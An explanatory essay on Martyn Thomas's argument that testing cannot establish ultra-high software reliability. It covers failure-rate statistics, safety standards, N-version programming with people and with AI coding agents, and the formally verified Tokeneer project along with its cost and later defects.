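# Martyn Thomas's case for formal methods and mathematical proof in critical software

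## What Thomas argues and why he says testing is not enough

Martyn Thomas is a British software engineer who has argued for decades that testing cannot show that safety-critical software is dependable. Such software controls railway signals, aircraft and nuclear reactor shutdown systems, and people can die when it fails. Thomas wants developers to write down in mathematics what the software must do, and then prove that the program they deliver has the properties that matter most.

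In 1983 Thomas and David Bean founded Praxis, a software company in Bath that used mathematical methods on ordinary commercial contracts when, by his account in Archives of IT's *Martyn Thomas CBE* (2018), nobody else was trying to. They sold it in 1992 to the accountants Touche Ross, later Deloitte, and Thomas stayed for five years as a consulting partner. When Deloitte, fearing lawsuits, told him to close the division that built critical systems, he sold it to the engineering firm Altran, and Deloitte made it a condition that he not move with it. He also served as an expert witness in large court cases over failed software projects, and from 2015 to 2018 he was the first IT Livery Company Professor of Information Technology at Gresham College, which gives free public lectures in London. His firm sold the methods he recommends, and most of his success stories come from that firm and its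 successor, which is a reason to treat them with some caution. His case against testing, however, rests mainly on arithmetic that anyone can check.

### The claim and its terms

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in the software such as a missing minus sign, from a failure, which is the system not doing what it should when it runs. A fault can sit in a program for years and do no harm until certain inputs trigger it. This causes much of the trouble with testing, because testers see only failures and can miss any fault their inputs don't trigger.

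In *Making Software ‘Correct by Construction’*, Thomas (2017) set three criteria for calling software correct. It must carry out the required functions and do nothing else. It must keep doing so for all possible inputs. And there must be very strong, independently verifiable evidence of both.

The first criterion requires an unambiguous statement of what the software is to do. Thomas thinks this cannot be written in English, and he cites every country's tax laws as evidence. Developers should therefore write a formal specification, a statement in mathematical notation that they can check for gaps and contradictions before anyone writes code. The second criterion rules out every kind of crash, from arithmetic overflow (a result too large for the space that holds it) to a program reading memory it should not read. The third is partly about money, because evidence that developers assemble only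 at the end costs too much. Each stage of the work must therefore produce its own evidence. In this way of working, which Thomas calls "correct by construction", developers check each step, from specification to design to code, against the step before.

Formal methods are the mathematically defined languages and techniques that make such checking possible. Many use static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. Thomas's usual example is SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language. Its tools turn a program into verification conditions, which are logical statements about particular points in the code. If the tools prove all of these conditions, the program has the property being checked. That property can be as simple as never dividing by zero or as demanding as meeting the whole specification.

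Thomas told Archives of IT that engineers have known since at least the mid-1960s that no amount of testing will find most of the errors in a program, because a program can be in too many different states. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), two specialists in software reliability, added in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that digital systems lack the continuity other engineers rely on. A bridge that carries ten tonnes will also carry nine, so one load test covers all lighter loads, but a program that handles one number correctly may fail on the next.

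A program is already a mathematical object, so Thomas concludes that engineers should find it easier to reason about than anything else they make. He often points out that bridge builders do the maths before they build, rather than putting up a bridge and then testing whether it falls down. The comparison is imperfect because bridge builders also add spare strength to cover whatever their maths missed, and Littlewood and Strigini could find no dependable equivalent for software.

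In *Safety-Critical Systems*, Thomas (2017) suggests that Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 may already require developers to use methods that yield strong evidence of safety. The Act obliges anyone who creates a risk at work to reduce it to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The courts read this as a duty to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

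### A million tests of one subtraction

Thomas's best-known example, from *Should We Trust Computers?* (Thomas, 2015), is a single line of code that calculates 1/(a−b) from two whole numbers, a and b. The program may pass a million tests, each with a different pair of values, but if a ever equals b, it will try to divide by zero and may crash.

Suppose a and b are 32-bit integers, each with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values, and a tester draws them independently and uniformly at random. The chance of hitting a = b is then one in 4.3 billion for a single test and about 1,000,000/2³², or 0.023%, over a million tests. A 99% chance of hitting the fault would take about 20 billion tests. A static analyser needs no test runs, because it reads the expression, generates the condition that a and b must differ at that point, and checks whether anything earlier in the program guarantees it. The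 tool can prove the condition if the programmer has put in a guard, and otherwise it flags the line immediately.

Thomas admits that the example is trivial, and a competent tester would try a = b on purpose. But he argues that a large program contains thousands of such calculations over hundreds of variables, and nobody can see by eye which combinations are dangerous. What tests can reveal also depends on where the inputs come from, and the sum above assumes one kind of source. If a and b were instead two thermometer readings from the same room, they would often be equal, and the fault would show up within minutes.

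### What failure-free running can show

Thomas argues that software has a probability of failure because the inputs a system receives in use arrive at random, and so its failures do too. Some engineers deny this, on the grounds that a given input either always triggers a fault or never does. Thomas uses two standard measures: the probability of failure on demand (pfd), for systems that act rarely, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, and the probability of failure per hour (pfh), for systems that run all the time.

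To claim with 99% confidence that software fails less often than r times per hour, a tester needs about 4.6/r hours of testing without a failure. This assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate. If that rate were r, the chance of running for t hours without a failure would be exp(−rt), and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. A tester who has seen no failures in t hours can therefore claim with confidence 1 − exp(−rt) that the rate is below r. For 99% confidence, rt must equal the natural logarithm of 100, which is about 4.6. For 95% confidence, the multiplier is about 3. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same multipliers and apply them to demands as well as hours.

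| Target | Failure-free evidence for 99% confidence | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 hours | 4,600 hours | about 190 days |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 46,000 hours | about 5 years |
| 1 in a billion hours (10⁻⁹) | 4.6 billion hours | about 500,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 demands (10⁻³) | 4,600 demands | depends on the length of a test |

The third row is the aviation target. Regulators want a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type. Thomas takes the derivation of this target from the computer scientist John Rushby. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, then each condition is allowed to occur about once in a billion hours.

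The last row is Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. Its software-based primary protection system needed a pfd of only 10⁻³, which Thomas accepts that testers could feasibly demonstrate. The target could be so modest because the software was not the only protection. A minister's 1991 answer in Hansard, titled *Sizewell B*, describes a secondary protection system that used no computer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short retrospective on their earlier paper, that the protection system as a whole had to reach 10⁻⁷.

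People have looked for ways to shorten the testing of aircraft software, such as testing many copies at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long this would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one unit would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, and running 10,000 units would only reduce the wait to 114 years. They allowed an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough. This exception doesn't cover flight control systems, which take ten or more inputs a second.

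Fixing each fault as it appears is also not enough, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up early and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from failure data on six experimental programs and estimated that the last fault they would need to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

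A third idea is to have separate teams write versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions failed independently, each once in 1,000 runs, all three would fail together once in a billion runs. Thomas rejects this idea too, citing an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that undermined the assumption of independence. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so different teams make mistakes on the same ones.

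### The conditions on such evidence

Even the modest figures in the table hold only under three conditions, which Thomas calls onerous. Future inputs must follow the same distribution as the test inputs. The testers must have detected and recorded every dangerous failure. The software must not have changed since the test.

Ladkin and Littlewood show how easily the first of these can fail to hold. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The maker reasonably leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating record. A customer then installs the software where that combination occasionally occurs by chance, and the software fails, although the new inputs match the old ones in every other respect. In another of their cases, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on satellite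 navigation signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

The third condition causes the most trouble in practice, because companies change software constantly and each change resets the count to zero. Thomas says the old tests keep their value only if someone proves that the change cannot affect the probability of failure.

Britain's nuclear industry works under these rules. Kuball (2024), in slides for the power company EDF Energy, describes tests that engineers generate at random from a model of how they expect the plant to use the device. Each test is independent of the last, and a separate checker, known as an oracle, has to catch every failure. Growth in computing power since 1993 has also made more testing feasible. University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear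 energy* reports a model for estimating reliability from software that runs on simulated hardware, which could allow huge numbers of simultaneous tests. By the formula above, about 525,000 simulated copies running for a year would supply the 4.6 billion hours. The number of hours needed is therefore a weaker objection than it was. It is harder to establish that the simulated inputs match the real ones and that the oracle misses nothing. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about oracles in 2011, and they denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show.

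### Where Thomas overstates it

Thomas's rule of thumb contains a small error. He says that 10,000 failure-free hours give 50% confidence in a rate of one failure per 10,000 hours, but with t = 1/r the formula gives 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Reaching 50% confidence takes only 0.69/r hours.

The 50% figure is the probability that a program will run without failure for as long again as it already has, a result Littlewood and Strigini derived in 1993. They took a Bayesian approach, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. If the observer initially treats every rate as equally plausible, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. Thomas draws this conclusion a few lines later, when he says that a program with a failure-free year behind it deserves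 only 50% confidence for the year ahead. That forecast is sound, but he has mistakenly attached its number to a claim about the failure rate. His 99% figure is unaffected. High confidence in the forecast requires much more evidence than high confidence in the rate. With the same starting belief, 99% confidence in one more failure-free year takes 99 failure-free years, while 99% confidence that the rate is no more than one failure a year takes 4.6.

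A more serious overstatement is his remark in 2015 that somebody who runs a million different tests without failure has "learnt nothing of value" about the probability of a future failure. By his own rule of 2017, if those tests represent real use, they support a pfd below 4.6 in a million at 99% confidence, which is over 200 times better than Sizewell B required. In an endnote to the 2015 lecture, Thomas withdraws much of the remark, saying that one can calculate a failure probability with truly random tests and strict assumptions, although this "will rarely be practical or adequate". The remark is fair for tests that a programmer makes up, since nobody can say what population they sample. A million passes also never show that failure is impossible, but they do bound how often it happens, which is what the owners of many systems need to know.

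On the System Safety mailing list for engineers, Thomas (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, challenged a member who had dismissed the whole idea of software reliability. He wrote that if one failure in 1,000 hours is tolerable, about 200 days of testing can demonstrate that level of reliability. Bishop (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, added that the British nuclear industry uses such testing on safety-critical systems, "so it is not just abstract theory".

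Thomas describes 10⁻⁹ as the guidance for flight-critical software, but Littlewood and Strigini note that the figure excludes software faults. Thomas had heard this before his lecture. In the exchange that includes Thomas (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, the engineer Mike Ellims reported a conversation with senior certifiers at the US Federal Aviation Administration, who applied the number only to hardware because they did not believe anyone could reliably calculate a failure rate for software. Regulators are therefore not asking for 500,000 years of tests. But this does little to strengthen the case for testing, because Littlewood and Strigini argue that if the figure comes from an analysis of how much risk passengers should bear, it has to cover failures from every cause, including design faults.

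### Proof, and what is left for tests to do

If testing cannot justify the most demanding reliability claims, some other evidence must. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which a tester has run software for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. In the most favourable case they describe, the tester must already have put that chance at 46% before testing began. Thomas would use proof to justify that prior confidence.

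In 1993 they cautioned that people and proof tools make mistakes, and that a proof is about a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. In 2011 they judged that the tools had improved, but complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Derek Jones, a software analyst on the mailing list, objected more bluntly that a formal specification is just a second program. In his view, a proof shows only that the two programs agree, so a mistake in both goes undetected.

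Thomas (2019), in *Fetzer*, replied that engineers can prove important properties, such as the absence of overflow, for any combination of inputs, and that "no feasible amount of testing can give that assurance". He is right about overflow, and Jones's objection hardly applies there, because we can know that a program should not overflow without knowing what the customer wants. The objection does hold for the broader claim that a program does what its users need, because code can be proved to meet a requirement that is itself wrong.

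Thomas has never proposed giving up testing, but he gives it an unusual role. Thomas (2014) wrote in *Scalability of Formal Methods* that testers should try to disprove the claim that the system is fit for purpose. Any fault they find also reveals a fault in the methods, tools or components that let it through, and the developers should correct those first. Finding one fault also suggests that the tests have missed several more. If the testers try their hardest and find nothing, the tests may be too weak, but the result should still increase justified confidence in the methods, and therefore in the system. Thomas told Archives of IT that tests are a "safety net" and that an error at that stage should come as a shock.

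Thomas treats how much testing this leaves as a matter of judgement. In July 2020, members of the mailing list argued over whether a team using SPARK could skip unit tests, which exercise one small piece of a program on its own. Olwen Morgan asked whether anyone could defend the omission in court if somebody died because of a defect that such a test might have caught. Thomas (2020), in *CbyC and unit testing*, responded by asking whether she could guarantee that her own unit tests would detect every error that any possible unit test would have detected. In another message that month, Thomas (2020) gave his view that unit tests would find so little in SPARK code that leaving them out is a sensible engineering decision. He would still test a unit heavily if he felt less sure of it, and he offered to change his mind if people with more recent experience gave him a convincing argument.

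## Faults in ordinary software and the standards meant to prevent them

In his 2015 lecture, Thomas cites figures to show that programmers make many mistakes, which makes the limits of testing matter more. Watts Humphrey, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed more than 8,000 programs by 810 industrial developers. The average developer introduced one fault in every nine lines, and even the best 1% introduced one in every hundred. Steve McConnell, in his handbook *Code Complete*, gives an industry average of 15 to 50 faults per 1,000 lines of delivered code. The consultant Capers Jones found about one fault per 1,000 lines in systems from the most quality-conscious companies in his sample, and more than seven in systems from the others.

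The fourth set comes from military aircraft. Andy German led a group at the defence company QinetiQ that independently advised the British Ministry of Defence on certifying them. His *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003) reported what static analysis had found in the software for flight controls, engine controls, anti-skid brakes and other systems, which ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code. The rate of "anomalies" varied widely with the programming language.

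| Source | What the count covers | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Humphrey, average developer | Faults introduced while programming | about 110 |
| Humphrey, best 1% | Faults introduced while programming | about 10 |
| McConnell, industry average | Faults in delivered code | 15 to 50 |
| Jones, most careful companies | Faults in delivered code | about 1 |
| Jones, other companies | Faults in delivered code | over 7 |
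| German, C | Anomalies found by static analysis | 26 to 167 on average, 500 at worst |
| German, Ada | Anomalies found by static analysis | 25 on average, 50 at worst |
| German, SPARK | Anomalies found by static analysis | 4 on average |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because Humphrey counted mistakes as programmers made them, while McConnell and Jones counted those left at delivery. Humphrey's figure of ten faults per 1,000 lines for the best developers is therefore compatible with Jones's figure of one for the best companies. Thomas warns that definitions of faults and lines also vary between authors, and he concludes only that software contains a lot of faults. German's low figure for SPARK also needs careful interpretation, because SPARK's tools remove many such anomalies during development, leaving fewer for later analysis to find.

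A count of faults also does not measure danger. German estimated that a typical military aircraft has about 500,000 lines of safety-critical software. At the average rate for Ada, that much code would contain 12,500 anomalies, but German found that only about 1% of anomalies had safety implications, which leaves about 125. Some of those might cause a failure every week and others once in thousands of years. A low count can also be misleading. Humphrey described a program that had supported a website for over two years. An audit found one functional fault and 16 security faults in it.

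All four sets of figures date from the 2000s, and companies have little reason to publish newer ones. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, complained in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) that many companies withhold even basic information about the number and severity of their defects. He contrasted this with American road safety, where researchers can use public accident records to relate risk to the design of a car.

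### What the integrity levels can promise

Regulators mostly rely on standards that govern how developers work. DO-178 covers aircraft software, and IEC 61508 is a general standard from which other industries have derived their own. Both sort software into integrity levels according to the risk it controls, and developers must do more at each higher level. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, reports that DO-178B, the edition that German's developers followed, sets 66 objectives for Level A, which is for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Level B drops one of these, Level C requires 57 and Level D only 28.

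IEC 61508 assigns a range of failure rates to each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs). The last column below shows the result of applying the 4.6/r rule to the least demanding rate in each range for systems that run continuously.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 hours (about 53 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million hours (about 525 years) |
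| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 46 million hours (about 5,250 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 460 million hours (about 52,500 years) |

Thomas argues that because nobody can demonstrate even SIL 1 by experiment, nobody can know that the extra practices at each level cut the failure rate by a factor of ten. He sees no evidence that following every SIL 4 practice would reliably achieve even SIL 1. Rushby raises the same doubt about DO-178B. The eight objectives that separate Level B from Level C supposedly reduce the failure rate from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, and one more supposedly reduces it to 10⁻⁹. By contrast, Thomas quotes the common position of international nuclear regulators, which is to treat any claim below 10⁻⁴ for a single software system "with extreme caution".

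Thomas overstates his objection at SIL 1. A hundred copies running on realistic inputs would accumulate 460,000 hours in about six months, which some manufacturers could afford. His objection is much stronger at SIL 3 and SIL 4, where the software would have to be in wide use before anyone had evidence that it was fit for use.

Level A differs from Level B in one objective, a kind of testing called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected it. At Level B, testers need only make the whole decision both true and false, which takes two tests. At Level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result on its own, which takes three. This becomes very expensive in real programs with many conditions in one decision. German found no discernible difference in anomaly rates between code developed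 to the two levels.

Thomas presents this as a finding about Level A and "lower" levels in general, but German compared only A and B, which share 65 of their 66 objectives. The result counts against one costly form of testing but gives little evidence on whether the other 65 objectives are worthwhile. Static analysis may also miss the kinds of fault that the extra tests remove. German thought the analysis was good value even when done on finished code, at an average of less than 0.4% of an aircraft's development cost.

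Thomas also complains that both standards allow mathematical specification and proof but do not require them. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, came with a supplement, DO-333, that lets developers meet some objectives by formal analysis instead of testing. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 reserves its strongest recommendation of formal methods for SIL 4. In his last Gresham lecture, *Computers and the Future*, Thomas (2018) said that the standards "need urgent revision", mainly because committees wrote them before taking cyberattacks seriously. An attacker can make several safety functions fail together, which undermines any calculation that treats their failures as independent.

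### The record in service

The obvious reply to Thomas is that certified aircraft rarely crash because of their software. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite the Airbus fleets, whose flight controls use more than one version of critical software. The fleets had flown an enormous number of hours with apparently no critical failure where the versions backed each other up. They mention one accident, to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008, in which a poor algorithm for filtering sensor readings played a part, but that software had no second version.

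Thomas concedes that many safety-critical systems "seem to be fit for purpose". He asks whether regulators have set their targets too strictly, or whether we have been lucky that most faults have not yet met the conditions that trigger them. We can't tell from the record. If a fleet flew 100 million hours without a critical software failure, and nobody changed the software, we could be 99% confident of a failure rate below about one in 22 million hours. That is very good, but it is nearly 50 times higher than one in a billion. The evidence also comes too late for the regulator who had to approve the first flight. The record does show that developers who follow these standards can produce software that serves the public well, though nobody can say which of the prescribed activities are responsible.

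### Several versions of one program

N-version programming, which takes a majority vote among separately written versions of a program, can be expected to give very low failure rates only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. A program counted as failing a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the output of a carefully checked reference program.

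Individually, the programs were very good. Every program failed on fewer than 1% of the tests, 23 of the 27 failed on fewer than 0.1%, and six never failed. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Even if all 27 had failed independently on 1% of the tests, the chance of any eight-way failure in a million tests would have been about one in 5,000. Defenders of the method replied that a better-controlled development process would keep the versions independent, but Thomas notes that later experimental and theoretical studies reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

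Littlewood and Rushby read the same experiments as showing that extra versions can still bring a considerable benefit on average. Their concern is that a regulator has to approve a particular system, and nobody can say how large the benefit is for that system.

N-version programming was also expensive, but language models have removed much of the cost. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, describes five versions of a drawing program that one developer built with AI in about 120 evening hours from a shared 23,000-line specification. Hickey used the versions to check one another, without any voting, and the most informative differences exposed gaps in the specification. For example, when a user working in green dragged the colour's saturation to zero and back, two versions returned red and two returned green, because the specification had no rule on whether to remember the hue.

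In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a post to the System Safety mailing list, Thomas (2026) pointed out that Hickey did not claim that the result was highly dependable. Knight and Leveson had attributed their result to people with similar training making similar mistakes, and Thomas suspected that language models might do the same. He hoped for more research before anyone relied on the technique for safety. Tockey (2026) replied that models trained on existing code would learn its common defects.

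Ron, Baudry and Monperrus supplied some of that research in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many had the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest that contains them.

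Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the approach, because majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Some groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their programs shared the same faults.

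### Pairing a tested program with one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose a different combination, which uses proof in the calculation. Their system has two channels, either of which can make it safe, for instance by shutting down a reactor. Channel A is complex, and engineers can estimate its pfd, pA, by testing. Channel B is simple enough that its developers can plausibly claim it is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. The probability that this claim is false is pB.

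The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance of a system failure is therefore no greater than the chance that A fails (pA) and B is imperfect (pB). Whether B is imperfect is fixed and doesn't depend on the demand, so if we know pA and pB, we can multiply them, and the system's probability of failure on demand is at most pA × pB. We can't do this with the failure rates of two ordinary programs, because a difficult input tends to make both fail.

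The idea grew out of Littlewood's work on the assessment of Sizewell B in the early 1990s. The reactor's software-based protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and a required pfd of 10⁻³. If assessors were 99% sure that the simpler second system was perfect, pB would be 0.01 and the combined pfd at most 10⁻⁵. To reach the 10⁻⁷ required of the whole, they would need to be 99.99% sure.

Such a number has no obvious source. A formal specification and a proof are good reasons for confidence, but they don't give a probability. Rushby interprets pB as the share of imperfect programs among all those that similar engineers might have written for the same problem by similar methods. By the formula for failure-free tests, showing that this share is below one in 10,000 would take about 46,000 comparable projects with no imperfect programs.

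The assessors' doubts about the two channels may also be linked. Suppose they think the engineers are equally likely to have understood the hazards well or badly. If the engineers understood them well, pA is 0.0002 and pB is 0.002. If they understood them badly, pA is 0.0018 and pB is 0.018. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, as before, but the average of the two products is 1.64 in 100,000, which is 64% higher than the product of the averages. Rushby describes one remedy, which is to set aside a probability for some common cause that would defeat both channels. The system's pfd can then never be lower than that probability, however good the channels are. A mistake in the requirements is an obvious example of such a cause, and Rushby thinks these mistakes are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems.

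### A case for each system

Thomas's preferred alternative to the standards comes from *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?*, a 2007 report from the US National Academies. He edited it with Jackson and Lynette Millett, so his praise for it is not independent. The report mainly recommends that developers state exactly which properties they claim for a system, and in what environment, then support those claims with a dependability case, a structured argument that combines tests, analysis such as proof, and facts about how the developers worked. Outsiders must be able to check the case, and as a rule of thumb, checking it should cost no more than a tenth of what building it cost. Developers may use any methods they like, but they need the expertise to choose well.

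Jackson explains why the claims should be about the physical world, not signals inside the machine. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a strong tailwind. Drawing on the accident report, Thomas writes in *How Can Software Be So Hard?* (2016) that the software allowed reverse thrust only when the landing gear on both sides was compressed. The aircraft touched down lightly with its weight mostly on one side, so full braking began about nine seconds late. It ran off the runway and two people died. The software had done what its requirements specified. Jackson argues that if the engineers had stated the property as "the aircraft is on the ground", they might have looked harder at whether their sensors could establish it.

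A dependability case makes such assumptions explicit so that a reviewer can question them. It can't supply evidence for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ when nobody has any, and much depends on whether the reviewer is good enough to notice what is missing. The report warns that the demand for evidence will stretch the best current practice to its limit. In 2017 Thomas knew of only one published standard for safety-critical software that took this approach, the British Civil Aviation Authority's rules for air traffic equipment. Jackson reports that the Ministry of Defence had moved towards the same approach in its software procurement.

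### Why practice stays the same

Thomas argues that companies do not adopt better methods because the market does not reward them. In 2018 he proposed a "Gresham's Law of software", after the principle that bad money drives out good. Bad software drives out good, he argued, because it is cheaper and quicker to write and so captures the market first. Chip makers, by contrast, invest heavily in correct designs because they will sell millions of identical copies.

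In an earlier lecture, *A Very Brief History of Computing, 1948-2015*, Thomas (2016) described how contracts make this worse. Customers sign vague and contradictory requirements, and suppliers profit from the "change requests" that follow when gaps appear. Customers complained, but even late and unreliable software brought them large benefits, so suppliers flourished without improving their methods. He made exceptions for a few fields, such as air traffic control, nuclear power and railway signalling.

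For much software, releasing early with faults may be reasonable. Thomas accepts that a teenager with a good idea for a free phone app is right to do so, because users will put up with errors in something useful. He calls this "innovation not engineering". He objects to companies that work the same way on systems that can kill people or ruin a business, where buyers usually can't judge the quality of the code before they pay for it.

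Thomas expects little to change until there is a major accident. Major improvements in engineering methods, he says, usually come only when an official inquiry into such an accident forces an industry to act. Even accidents did little to improve software when Jackson wrote in 2009. No American government agency was responsible for investigating software failures, or even for recording the fatal accidents that software had helped to cause, and accident reports that blamed software seldom gave enough detail for other developers to learn from.

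## Projects built with formal methods and what they showed

Thomas cites finished projects to answer the many developers who believe that formal methods cost too much and work only on small programs. He describes one project, Tokeneer, in far more detail than the others.

In 2002, suppliers were telling the US National Security Agency (NSA) that level 5 and above of the Common Criteria were too difficult and expensive. The Common Criteria is an international standard for computer security with seven levels of assurance. The NSA asked Praxis to test that claim by rebuilding part of Tokeneer, a research system that controls the door to a secure room. A user puts a smart card in a reader and a finger on a scanner, and the software unlocks the door if the card is valid and the fingerprint matches. An American firm, SPRE, wrote simulators for the door, the reader and the scanner, and later tested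 Praxis's software.

### How Praxis built Tokeneer

*Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) describes the work step by step, beginning with requirements. On the first day the engineers separated the core functions, which would get the full formal treatment, from the support software. They also listed the properties that security depended on. For example, the software may unlock the door only if it holds a valid user's card or a guard's card.

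The engineers then wrote a specification of about 100 pages in Z, a notation based on logic and set theory, with an English explanation. A Z specification describes the states a system can be in, such as door open or door closed, and the operations that change them, but not how the program will carry out those operations. Because the engineers had also written the security properties in Z, they could prove, before anyone wrote code, that the specified system had them.

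The team then wrote a formal design, also in Z, which added detail missing from the specification. Where the specification allowed either logging out an administrator or finishing a slow user's entry, the design gave priority to the logout. The audit log, which the specification had treated abstractly, became a set of files with room for 1,024 entries each. To check a design against its specification, engineers write down which abstract state each detailed state represents, then prove that every operation in the design does something the specification allows. The team did this only where the match was not obvious. Thomas says that writing down how the states correspond and trying a few sample proofs can uncover most of the errors.

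Partway through the design, the NSA changed the requirements to test how the process would cope. The new requirement was that users with a recent authorisation on their card could enter without a second fingerprint check.

The engineers wrote the core in SPARK and ran its tools before they compiled or reviewed the code. They had to show, for example, that the number of entries in the audit log always equals 1,024 × (files in use − 1) plus the entries in the current file. With three files in use and 100 entries in the current one, the total must be 2,148. Every procedure that adds an entry or starts a new file must keep this equation true. In 2003 the engineers justified this by hand. The company that develops the SPARK tools later turned the equation into a condition that the tools check, as AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) explains.

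The team finished with system tests derived from the formal design. They ran no separate unit tests because they believed SPARK had already removed most of the errors such tests catch.

### What the project cost

Three people worked on Tokeneer part-time for between nine months and a year. The core came to 9,939 lines of code.

| Phase | Person-days | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28.6 | 11% |
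| Requirements | 26.0 | 10% |
| Specification | 31.2 | 12% |
| Design of the core | 39.0 | 15% |
| Code and proof of the core | 75.4 | 29% |
| System test | 10.4 | 4% |
| Support software and integration | 41.6 | 16% |
| Acceptance | 7.8 | 3% |
| Total | 260.0 | 100% |

Dividing the core's lines by the total effort gives 38 lines a day. Thomas says this startled the NSA, because none of its own projects had come close to that rate.

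The figure slightly overstates productivity because SPRE did much of the system testing, and its time is not in the table. System testing normally takes about 25% of the effort on Praxis projects. At that share, the project would have needed about 333 days, and productivity would have been about 30 lines a day. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work. *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008) criticised a passage in which the programmers had typed out the name of each log file separately, so that changing the name would take 17 edits. Such repetition raises the line count without adding function.

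### What testers and researchers found

SPRE simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks, with each operation occurring about as often as it would in real life. The testers found no critical or major failures and two minor ones that counted against the project, both omissions from the user manual. Thomas told his audience that SPRE had reported "zero defects", but Barnes and colleagues claim only 90% confidence that reliability exceeded 0.9999 in the scenarios tested. They note that showing no defects remained would require exhaustive testing, which is impossible in practice.

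The NSA released the whole Tokeneer project in 2008, and by 2011 researchers had found five defects in the core, according to Barnes (2011), in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods*. Two were harmless in the code as it stood, and the other three were potential security weaknesses. AdaCore's summary page, *Tokeneer*, counts four defects.

One of these defects was in code that the team had proved free of run-time errors. The program read a number of seconds from a file and multiplied it by ten before checking that it was in the permitted range, so a large enough number would cause an overflow. A security officer could have used this to crash the software, possibly with the door open. The team had left this kind of overflow check out of the proof because the tools of the time handled it badly. In another case, the programmer had written "and" instead of "or", which could clear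 a warning that the audit log had failed. A reader found this mistake by browsing the code for less than an hour.

Tokeneer's five defects in 9,939 lines amount to about 0.5 per 1,000, half the rate that Capers Jones found at the most careful companies. The comparison probably understates Tokeneer's quality, since few programs of its size have had so many researchers looking for mistakes. Barnes also cites a review by Yannick Moy and Angela Wallenburg, who found that the most significant errors were in the support software. The same engineers wrote the support software and the formally developed core, so this is some evidence that formal methods reduced serious errors, although the two parts did different jobs.

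When AdaCore moved the code to a newer version of SPARK, the tools at first left 234 checks unproved. Its engineers reduced these to 39, which they justified by hand. They then planted four vulnerabilities in the code, including a back door and an information leak, and the tools caught all four.

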